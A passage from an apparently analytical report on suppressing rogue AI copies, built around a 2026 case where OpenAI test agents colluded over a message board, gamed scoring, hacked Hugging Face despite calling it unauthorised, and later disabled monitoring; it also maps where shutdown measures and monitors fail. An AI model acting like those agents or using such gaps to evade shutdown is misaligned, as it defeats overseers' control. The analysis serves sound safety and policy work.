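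In the story, the emergency effort begins in late 2027, more than a year after the first copies appear. As with Colonial Pipeline, the priority changes only after a shock. A far more capable AI escapes from its developer, and the United States and China start working together on secure hardware that would cut rogue AIs off from computing power.

In the story, governments have that long partly because the AI population grows slowly. It goes from 100,000 copies to a million between November and early 2027, doubling only every month or so. If it doubled every five days, the same increase would take 17 days, and officials would have much less time to get used to the copies.

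## How institutions reacted to AI agents caught outside control in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest so far to a real test of how companies and governments react to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents ran on OpenAI's servers and OpenAI could switch them off, so they were not a rogue AI population. But people still had to notice them, work out whose they were, decide how much they mattered and stop them. The companies and outside investigators have since published enough dates to measure how long each step took.

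### Weeks of warnings inside OpenAI

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack, and meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

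The agents were trying to get a better test score. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI had several chances to step in earlier. In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. OpenAI admits in its technical report on the incident that staff traced the alert to the hacking test and the message board, and that the people on call advised that the test didn't have to stop.

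On 5 July, after the agents' traffic crashed an internal service, responders found that the agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. But the response's leaders didn't know about the message board or didn't see why it mattered, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July.

This is a small case of tolerance, and it happened under easier conditions than any police force will have. OpenAI owned the machines, needed no warrant or foreign help, and had staff who knew which test the agents belonged to. It failed mainly because it didn't give the problem enough priority, and partly because the late May observation apparently never reached the people who needed it in July.

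The agents had a new message board by 8 July, about a day after testing resumed. Booters took a similar time to return after the FBI seized their domains, with a median of 19 hours. No old copy of the agents had to survive. The new agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed, and they found another way to communicate. The tendency to do so probably came from the model's weights, which deleting the old messages had not changed.

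### Nine days to find the attacker

The attack on Hugging Face began on Saturday 11 July. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

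Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware, which cited a Wall Street Journal report.

Hugging Face may not deserve all the credit for that. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Some of the attackers may have reached the end of their test, a limit that copies paying for their own servers would not have.

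On 16 July Hugging Face announced the attack. It knew that a system of autonomous AI agents was responsible, but not which model they ran on or who had started them. It had already reported the incident to law enforcement, probably including the FBI. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, relaying a Reuters report, says Hugging Face had contacted the bureau before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. The FBI declined to comment, so its role in the investigation is unclear.

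The breakthrough came on 19 July, when a different alert from OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on the company's own network and staff began stopping the test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

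| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent communicating and using the internet without permission | About 6 weeks before |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace an alert to the test and let it continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline | 6 days before |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 0 |
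| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends | 2 days after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, having told law enforcement | 5 days after |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test | 8 days after |
| 20 July | The two companies connect the attack to OpenAI's agents | 9 days after |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that all work with the main model's family has stopped | 12 days after |
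| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version | 18 days after |

Accounts differ on when OpenAI realised its agent was responsible. Two people told Reuters that it did so after reading Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data, and found the first evidence of its involvement on 20 July. It told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but didn't say which. Attribution took five days by the first account and nine by OpenAI's.

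Nine days is fast compared with most cybercrime investigations, because the two companies had the evidence between them: Hugging Face had the victim's records and OpenAI had the attacker's. With a rogue AI population, nobody would have the attacker's records, unless a hosting company had kept them without knowing what they were. Investigators might get as far as Hugging Face did by itself, establishing that the attackers were AI agents running on an unknown model. If the agents had been copying themselves and doubling every five days, there would have been about 3.5 times as many after nine days.

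Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote afterwards that the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agents were so sophisticated. People who know the industry made that guess, and it was a good one. A government ministry in the same position might well have suspected a hostile intelligence service, as some players in RAND's exercise did.

### Switching the agents off

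Hugging Face protected only itself when it shut the agents out. From 13 to 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests attacked the company's internal networks and gained full control of a research cluster. Only OpenAI could stop the attacks at their source.

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and the same day the company blocked the hacking test from running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the main model's family and locked away its weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, a low-traffic one that the earlier sweep had missed.

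The missed version is useful for forecasting a larger shutdown. OpenAI had undisputed authority and owned the computers, but it still took ten days from the alert of 19 July to deal with the last version. The missed version was inconspicuous, as the last copies of a rogue population would probably be.

OpenAI also had little to lose commercially by shutting this model down. It was a research prototype that only a small number of employees used, and the company had never planned to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, was still on sale at the end of August. OpenAI argues that the version it sells has safeguards that were missing in the test, which is a fair reason to treat it differently. A hosting company that had to close paying customers' accounts would face a harder choice than OpenAI did.

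The shutdown was about as easy as a shutdown of this kind can be, so the incident is better evidence of how institutions recognize and prioritize rogue agents than of how well they can suppress them. Recognition was poor for weeks and then good. Priority rose from low to very high within about two days, much as it did for the US government after Colonial Pipeline, although the damage here was slight.

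### What OpenAI changed

The company's later measures delayed its own model development. It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the newest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. At the end of August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though some research was slowly resuming.

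OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in such training or in tests. If the monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, it pages researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

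The 30-minute rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. Under the rule, the default is to stop the agents if people are unsure. Police work against cybercrime has the opposite default. A government could hardly apply such a rule to other people's servers, but a cloud provider might apply something like it to its own.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably a bit optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what behaviour to look for, and the next incident may look different. The rule also depends on which alerts count as severe. The June alert concerned suspicious network traffic and might not have qualified.

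Hugging Face's CEO, Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and called for "radical transparency", including the release of details for the industry to study, and for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He had also said that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. As of late July, Hugging Face had given a detailed account of the attack and OpenAI only a short one, as Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI released its full technical report on 26 August, together with the one by Wijk and colleagues.

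### State and federal officials

State officials went furthest in responding to the incident. Fifteen state attorneys general took it up, and Alabama issued a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his department was also watching whether the rest of the AI industry complied with state law.

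California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His claims rest on the state's ban on unfair business practices and its law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Both are old and very general, and neither requires him to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face, as a criminal hacking charge probably would. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from "OpenAI's unsafe experiments".

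Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also asking for $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every violation he proves, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted one violation for each of about 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. A court might count many more, for instance one for every customer the company misled about safety. Even then, the order to change its practices would probably matter more than the money.

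*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has been transparent and has worked constructively with the office of California Attorney General Bonta. But in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

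That dispute matters for the recognition step because it shows how much officials rely on OpenAI for information. They learned whose agents these were because OpenAI announced it publicly, and they still depend on the company to learn about most of its other incidents. The state has subpoena powers and OpenAI has a known address there, but the state says that after months it still doesn't have a full list of incidents.

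In Washington, much of the public response came from the Senate. Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, in addition to the September hearing and his liability bill with Chris Murphy. The FBI has had the case since July, but a criminal investigation can go on for a long time before anything becomes public, so the FBI's silence is weak evidence of how much priority it gave the case.

Officials directed nearly all of this activity at OpenAI. They had no other target, since the agents were no longer running when officials got involved. The lawsuit came 128 days after the attack began, which is a normal pace for a lawsuit. It might improve how companies test their next models, but we can infer almost nothing from its timing about how fast a government would act against copies that were still running.

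### More than 80 losses of control

The later disclosures help show whether institutions became more alarmed by such incidents or got used to them. By November OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents, or at most a third.

The complaint describes some of the attacks that OpenAI and others have identified since July. The targets included databases of code that many applications rely on, public information websites, and foreign government databases with sensitive health information. These are allegations, and the wording doesn't make clear whether the attacks came before or after the one on Hugging Face. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that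 models become harder to supervise as they get more capable.

The legal response grew stronger, from a report to the FBI in July to an investigation in September and a lawsuit in November. As incidents accumulated, Bonta could argue that the Hugging Face incident was part of a pattern.

Reactions seem to have weakened with each new incident, however. The attack on Hugging Face led to outside investigators, an FBI report and a Senate hearing. Bonta's complaint mentions the break-ins to foreign health databases as part of a list. On their own, they might have been a diplomatic matter, since a foreign government that traced one to American servers could reasonably ask whether an American agency was behind it.

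Some of the 80 incidents may have been trivial. Loss of control could include both an agent visiting a website it wasn't supposed to and an agent breaking into a hospital database, so the count doesn't show that all 80 were as serious as what happened in July. OpenAI has also built a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions, so a higher count may partly reflect better detection.

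Still, ransomware became ordinary in roughly this way. The first cases made the news, and later ones were just recorded in annual statistics, until an attack closed a pipeline. A rogue AI population appearing in 2027 would follow many reports of agents outside control, most of which did little harm. Officials would understand the problem better than they did in June 2026, but they might also assume that some company would fix it, as OpenAI did in July.

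### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Many people who followed the incident object to calling the agents rogue because they think the word shifts blame from the company to its software. In his complaint, Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws. The computer scientist Vishal Misra, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and the website Techdirt saw carelessness or negligence. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that OpenAI's announcement was public relations first and an admission of fault second. He wrote that lawyers would have drafted his press release if he had committed a felony hack.

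OpenAI's own findings strongly support these critics. The company had turned off safeguards for the test and wasn't running its reasoning monitors. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Earlier training had also rewarded some complicated forms of cheating. In later experiments, running the models with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

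Wijk and colleagues found agents that joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then reminded itself that the goal was a solution. Another was reluctant to run unauthorised code until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. Some agents refused to take part, including one that described what it saw as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and concluded, "We should not."

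This evidence has weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked at about 1,300 transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report mentions any removal that was important to their conclusions. And a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted. Still, the passages strongly suggest that the agents had some information about where the limits were.

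Both sides can be right, because they are mostly answering different questions. Bonta and Misra ask who should have prevented the attack, and the answer is OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents behaved once nobody was stopping them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. That complaint is partly fair when applied to anyone who thinks OpenAI's negligence was the only problem. Fixing the company's test environment wouldn't change how a similar model behaves on somebody else's computer without those safeguards.

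The hundredfold reduction is less reassuring for a large population than for a single agent. If it applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would be left. That calculation is crude, because the agents influenced each other and seven alone might not have achieved anything. But agents that can replicate don't need to start in large numbers.

The refusals also suggest that capturing one copy may not show investigators how the rest would behave. Agents that saw the same message board made different choices, depending partly on what others had posted. Investigators would have to run a captured copy many times, and perhaps in groups, to find out what the population was likely to do.

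The word officials choose for an incident affects where they look first. An official who regards the July attack as corporate negligence will look for the company behind the next one. That was the right approach to the incidents of 2026, because finding the company gives officials a defendant, someone to subpoena and usually a way to shut the agents down. But if the agents ran on stolen or openly published weights, the same official could spend weeks looking for a company that could shut them down when none existed.

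## Who could order a coordinated shutdown, and with what powers

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a new law, by placing them under Commerce Department export controls. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify security weaknesses and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody.

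The order came on 12 June and the models were back on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. By the same account, the government's new arrangements with AI companies are in practice a licensing system.

The government could act this fast because one company controlled the servers, had a known address and stood to lose a lot by disobeying. A rogue AI population would have no such owner. An export control limits what a company may supply, so it wouldn't stop copies already running on other people's machines. Officials could try a similar rule on hosting companies, but they would first have to work out which customers were AIs.

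### Who controls what the copies need

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, lists six steps for stopping an AI in the United States, from monitoring by the developer to cutting the electricity. Different organisations control different steps. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from a Georgetown University research centre, says that whoever can carry out a shutdown order may not be the company that built the AI.

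The table adds payment firms and the owners of private devices, because a rogue population would depend on them too. The times are rough estimates that assume the controller already knows exactly what to switch off.

| Controller | What it can cut off | Who can order it in the United States | Time needed | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Models on its own servers | The company; the Commerce Department, through export controls; a court | Minutes to hours | Copies of stolen or open weights |
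| Cloud or hosting company | Rented machines | The company, under its terms of service; a court | Hours, or days with a court order | Accounts in false names; hosts that ignore complaints |
| Network and domain operators | Domain names and connections | The companies; a court | Hours for one domain, much longer for a network | Copies that find another route |
| Payment firms and exchanges | Accounts and withdrawals | The companies; a court; perhaps the Treasury | Hours to days | Cryptocurrency that the copies hold themselves; hijacked computers |
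| Owners of private hardware | Their own devices | The owner; a judge, through a removal warrant | Days to weeks | Foreign devices; owners who notice nothing |
| Electricity companies | Power to a building | Nobody who could do it quickly | Unknown | Sites with backup power |

Developers can act fastest, but only on their own servers. If the copies were small programs that relied on a model such as Claude or GPT over the internet, the model's developer could disable them by cancelling their accounts, unless they could switch to an open-weight model.

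Companies have begun to sell tools for this kind of shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. The tool should work well for a business whose own agent misbehaves, but it would be less effective against an agent that had opened accounts nobody knew about. Colgan and colleagues give such unknown accounts as the main reason that cancelling credentials might fail.

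A shutdown tool also needs something to trigger it. Anthropic tested its monitoring for a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, by running 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Both the monitoring and the models have probably improved since then.

Hosting companies have the most useful power over rented machines, because their contracts usually let them suspend an account without a court order. Colgan and colleagues imagine a case in which the host doesn't do so. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it at a data centre where it leases space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version, and the firm's own monitoring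 looks normal. An outsider would have to persuade the data centre to shut down a customer that pays its bills and sees no problem. A court could order a shutdown if the data centre refused, but that would take time.

Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so a rogue copy could run in many more places than could have trained it. Most of those places are smaller and less conspicuous than the data centres that governments already watch.

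Cutting the electricity has turned out to be one of the hardest options. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues consider an AI that runs on identifiable hardware and can't quickly set itself up elsewhere. They don't expect cutting the power to work against one that can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

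Payment firms could make it harder for the copies to rent computing by freezing their money. An exchange can freeze an account, and the issuers of some cryptocurrencies that track the dollar can freeze the coins at a given address. Nobody can freeze Bitcoin this way, so the authorities would need the private key, as the FBI had in the Colonial Pipeline case, or have to wait for the copies to spend the money somewhere that checks its customers' identities.

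The Treasury might try sanctions, which make it illegal for Americans to deal with a target, but it is unclear whether sanctions can apply to something without an owner. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't sanction some of the software behind Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, because nobody could own or control that software and so it wasn't property. Coins in an AI's wallet are different because the AI can spend them, but a court would still have to decide whose they were.

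The FBI can delete malware from devices in people's homes under a warrant, as it did with PlugX, but only if it has a technical way to access them and they are in the United States.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested that AI chips should need a valid licence to work, according to Axios. Authorities could then stop a chip running a rogue copy by not renewing its licence, without having to find the building it was in. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need to be made harder to circumvent, and every country with access to the chips would have to take part. The scheme also wouldn't affect chips that people already own, or the ordinary processors in cheap home devices.

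### The Conficker Working Group

Network and domain operators once tried something close to a worldwide shutdown, mostly without government orders. Their target was Conficker, a worm that began to spread among Windows computers in November 2008. By January 2009, estimates ranged from about 9 million to 15 million infected machines.

Each day, every infected machine used the date to calculate 250 internet domain names, then contacted them for instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one of those names to take control of the machines. But every machine did the same calculation, so researchers who analyzed the worm's code could work out the next day's names as easily as its creators could.

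In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition to register or block the domain names first. It included ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, and the companies that run the main domain registries. Other members were China's national registry, security companies such as Symantec, university researchers and the volunteer group Shadowserver. Members pointed many of the names at their own servers, which also let them count the infected machines. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the malware's authors.

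The authors responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread across more than 100 countries' domains. The group had a few weeks to persuade registries to block the names, and most registries did. A week later the authors got an update through using direct connections between infected machines, which didn't depend on domain names. They used it to install spam software and a fake antivirus program. They never made much more use of the network and eventually abandoned it.

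The worm itself was still on nearly a million machines six years later, when researchers at Delft University of Technology studied the cleanup. If the lower estimate for 2009 is about right, the number of infected machines had halved roughly every two years, which may largely reflect people replacing old computers. The researchers found that national centres set up to help owners clean their machines had made no visible difference. The working group thought its biggest failure was not getting infected computers cleaned.

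The response to the Conficker worm is good evidence that companies and registries can cooperate across borders without a treaty. A Chinese registry worked alongside American companies, even though the worm had caused much less harm than people feared. The participants' technical staff already knew and trusted each other, which probably helped more than any formal authority would have.

But blocking the domains worked because a machine infected with Conficker did very little without instructions. A copy of an AI makes its decisions with a model running on its own machine, so cutting it off from a central server might not change its behaviour much. Defenders also couldn't calculate in advance which addresses it would contact. They would have to take away its computer, its money or its whole network connection. A million neglected machines that each still ran a working AI would be much worse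 than a million idle ones.

The timing is also discouraging. The coalition was announced about three months after the worm appeared. In that time, a population that doubled every five days would grow more than 200,000-fold if nothing limited it. It would run short of suitable computers long before then, but a group that formed only after the population was discovered would start very late.

### The missing agency

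On an AI safety forum, one participant asked which agency was responsible for shutting down a rogue AI and found little earlier discussion of the practicalities. The participant's best guess was a cybercrime unit in the US Defense Department. Britain's AI Security Institute seemed to understand the problem better, but it wasn't equipped to pursue an AI across borders. The participant also thought the responsible agency should at least hold drills.

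In the United States, several agencies could each carry out part of a shutdown. The FBI can get warrants to remove the AIs from computers, Cyber Command can attack foreign servers, as it did with TrickBot and REvil, and the Commerce Department can restrict what AI companies supply. If each agency waited for another to take the lead, a known population could keep running.

An agency in charge would also have to know when to act. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies didn't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. Detection depended mostly on AI developers testing and monitoring their own models, with little outside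 checking, and open-weight models were especially hard to track. The report came out a year before the attack on Hugging Face, which exposed several of the same problems inside one company.

Feldgoise and colleagues write that before issuing an order, an official would have to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check afterwards that it worked. With a rogue population, the official would have to answer these questions again for each hosting company and each country.

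### Emergency powers proposed in 2026

The main federal proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

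Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend. That covers almost anything a rogue AI might do, but the bill applies only to certain systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), training the system must have cost more than $100 million in computing, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Incidents during structured testing don't count, so the bill might not have covered the July attack, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

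The bill's bigger weakness for this purpose is that it acts on companies, requiring them to keep the ability to shut down their own systems. If the rogue copies ran on stolen weights at fifty hosting companies, the developer could fully comply with a shutdown order and the copies would keep running. Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

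In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the year. He will have more influence from January, when he becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. The rules included a kill switch, an idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The state published its recommendations in November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counted three shutdown proposals in California and Congress that month, none of them law. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, thinks it is still dangerously unclear who would use such a power, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

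In September the British government rejected a proposal for a legal mechanism to switch off dangerous AI. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, the government reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available elsewhere. This argument is fair for models that companies offer to the public, but weaker for rogue copies, because a country that removes the copies on its own territory leaves fewer to spread. If every medium-sized country reasoned as Britain did, each could wait for the United States to act.

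### Emergency plans

China has gone further than most countries in including AI in its emergency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese emergency law divides the response to any disaster into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. Guidelines from September 2025 apply these phases to companies that provide generative AI, and define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

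China therefore has an established system for mobilising people and resources, and its officials know they may have to use it in an AI emergency. That could save days in a crisis. But Zhang and colleagues write that much of the technical work remains undone, and that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems. The guidelines are addressed to service providers, so they have the same problem as the American bill if an AI population has no provider.

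The paper recommends that China require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safety measures at each level. It compares this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. Dealing with an AI population that had already escaped would require emergency measures, the equivalent of fire escapes.

Several governments have deadlines for reporting incidents. California's law gives large developers 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's gives them 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Lieu's bill would allow 15 days. These differences matter because a population that doubled every five days would be about 1.5 times its original size after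 72 hours and eight times its original size after 15 days. However, the deadlines matter only if a developer knows about the copies, and nobody has to report a population that runs on an open-weight model and whose origin is unknown.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, tries to match responses to types of incident. An accidental loss of control, such as trading systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, calls for automatic circuit breakers like those that halt a falling stock market. An adversarial one, in which an AI deliberately works against human control, calls for officials to escalate measures step by step. Both types have three classes of response. For an adversarial AI, the mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The second includes shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power and a joint international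 response. In the most severe, governments shut off power and factories and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

A rogue AI population could be hard to place in this scheme. Copies that do paid programming work and move when a host closes their account aren't trying to defeat humanity, but they would adapt to defenders' actions, so a circuit breaker designed for an accident might not stop them. Gruetzemacher also limits his framework to incidents that threaten a catastrophe, and the first visible population might well look too small to qualify. He leaves out how officials would detect and verify such an incident.

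He treats containment and removal as separate jobs. An AI could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again once the emergency measures ended, so he wants governments to eliminate the threat before they relax those measures. That is hard if the measure is a network shutdown that businesses can bear for only a few days.

### Last resorts

Some players in Smith and colleagues' RAND exercise suggested using electromagnetic pulse weapons against a rogue AI. Vermeer, also at RAND, examines that idea and two others in more detail in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considers measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, so he leaves out more local ones such as cutting power to particular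 data centres.

**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces a pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground, but the pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. It would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, an ordinary metal-clad building without windows would weaken the field tenfold, so computers in data centres might survive while the power grid did not. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using a pulse this way could be met.

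**Internet shutdown.** The three ways Vermeer considers include making the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that tell data where to go. This could make most of the internet unreachable, but many of those companies are outside the United States. Another is to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that operate these servers have their headquarters in the United States, so this is probably the easier option. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired. But software needs domain names much less than people do, and an AI could use the numerical addresses instead.

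The third way is to physically disconnect cables. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though private links and satellites would still carry some.

All three would hinder the AI's spread but wouldn't remove any copies. Defenders would then have to find and delete the copies without using the internet to coordinate, while hospitals, banks and food suppliers struggled with the same outage.

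**AI tools.** Vermeer describes two kinds of program that don't exist yet. One, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto the machines the rogue AI was using and waste their computing power. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue copies and delete them. It could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI relied on hijacked machines, which might make up for the restrictions needed to keep it under control, but those restrictions might also make it too weak to win. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, though highly speculative. The tools could also get out of control, and a government that released self-copying software onto foreign computers would be doing much of what it accused the rogue AI of doing.

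Vermeer's results suggest that governments don't have a decisive weapon, but he didn't assess ordinary measures such as closing accounts and cleaning machines. He concludes that governments would have to rely on rapid action with partners and should arrange this before a crisis.

Whether governments would use any means necessary, as people who expect suppression sometimes say, probably depends heavily on what officials believe about the risk. Suppose a worldwide internet shutdown costs $50 billion a day (an invented figure), or $350 billion for a week, and the worst the AI could do is cause the $10 trillion loss from the earlier example. A week's shutdown is worth its cost only if it lowers the probability of that loss by at least 3.5 percentage points. The AI population outranked a ransomware gang once the probability of the loss was above 1 in 56,000. An official could therefore sensibly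 make a rogue AI the top criminal case and still refuse to turn off the internet for it, even if the probability were a thousand times that threshold.

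## Whether a concerted effort would succeed

Willingness to suppress a rogue AI population and success in doing it need separate evidence. A government can want every copy gone and still fail to remove them, and a population could die out with hardly anyone trying because its copies couldn't pay for their servers. This section assumes that the major powers and the main AI and cloud companies have agreed to remove every copy. To succeed, they would have to remove copies faster than the copies replace themselves.

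### Growth, removal and refuges

A one-line equation describes most of this contest:

dN/dt = (r − s)N

N is the number of running copies. Each copy produces new ones at a rate r per day, and defenders remove a fraction s of the copies per day, so the population changes at the rate dN/dt = (r − s)N. Starting from N₀ copies, there are N₀e^((r − s)t) after t days. The population grows if r is larger than s and shrinks if r is smaller, doubling or halving in about 0.69/|r − s| days. If copies double every five days when nobody interferes, r is about 0.14.

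The rates will differ from place to place. A large cloud company may close an account within hours of a complaint, but perhaps nobody will ever inspect an old TV box. The equation therefore applies separately to each place, and the total reaches zero only if s exceeds r everywhere that copies survive. Any place where s is smaller than r is a refuge, which could be an uncooperative country, a careless hosting company, or a type of device that nobody maintains.

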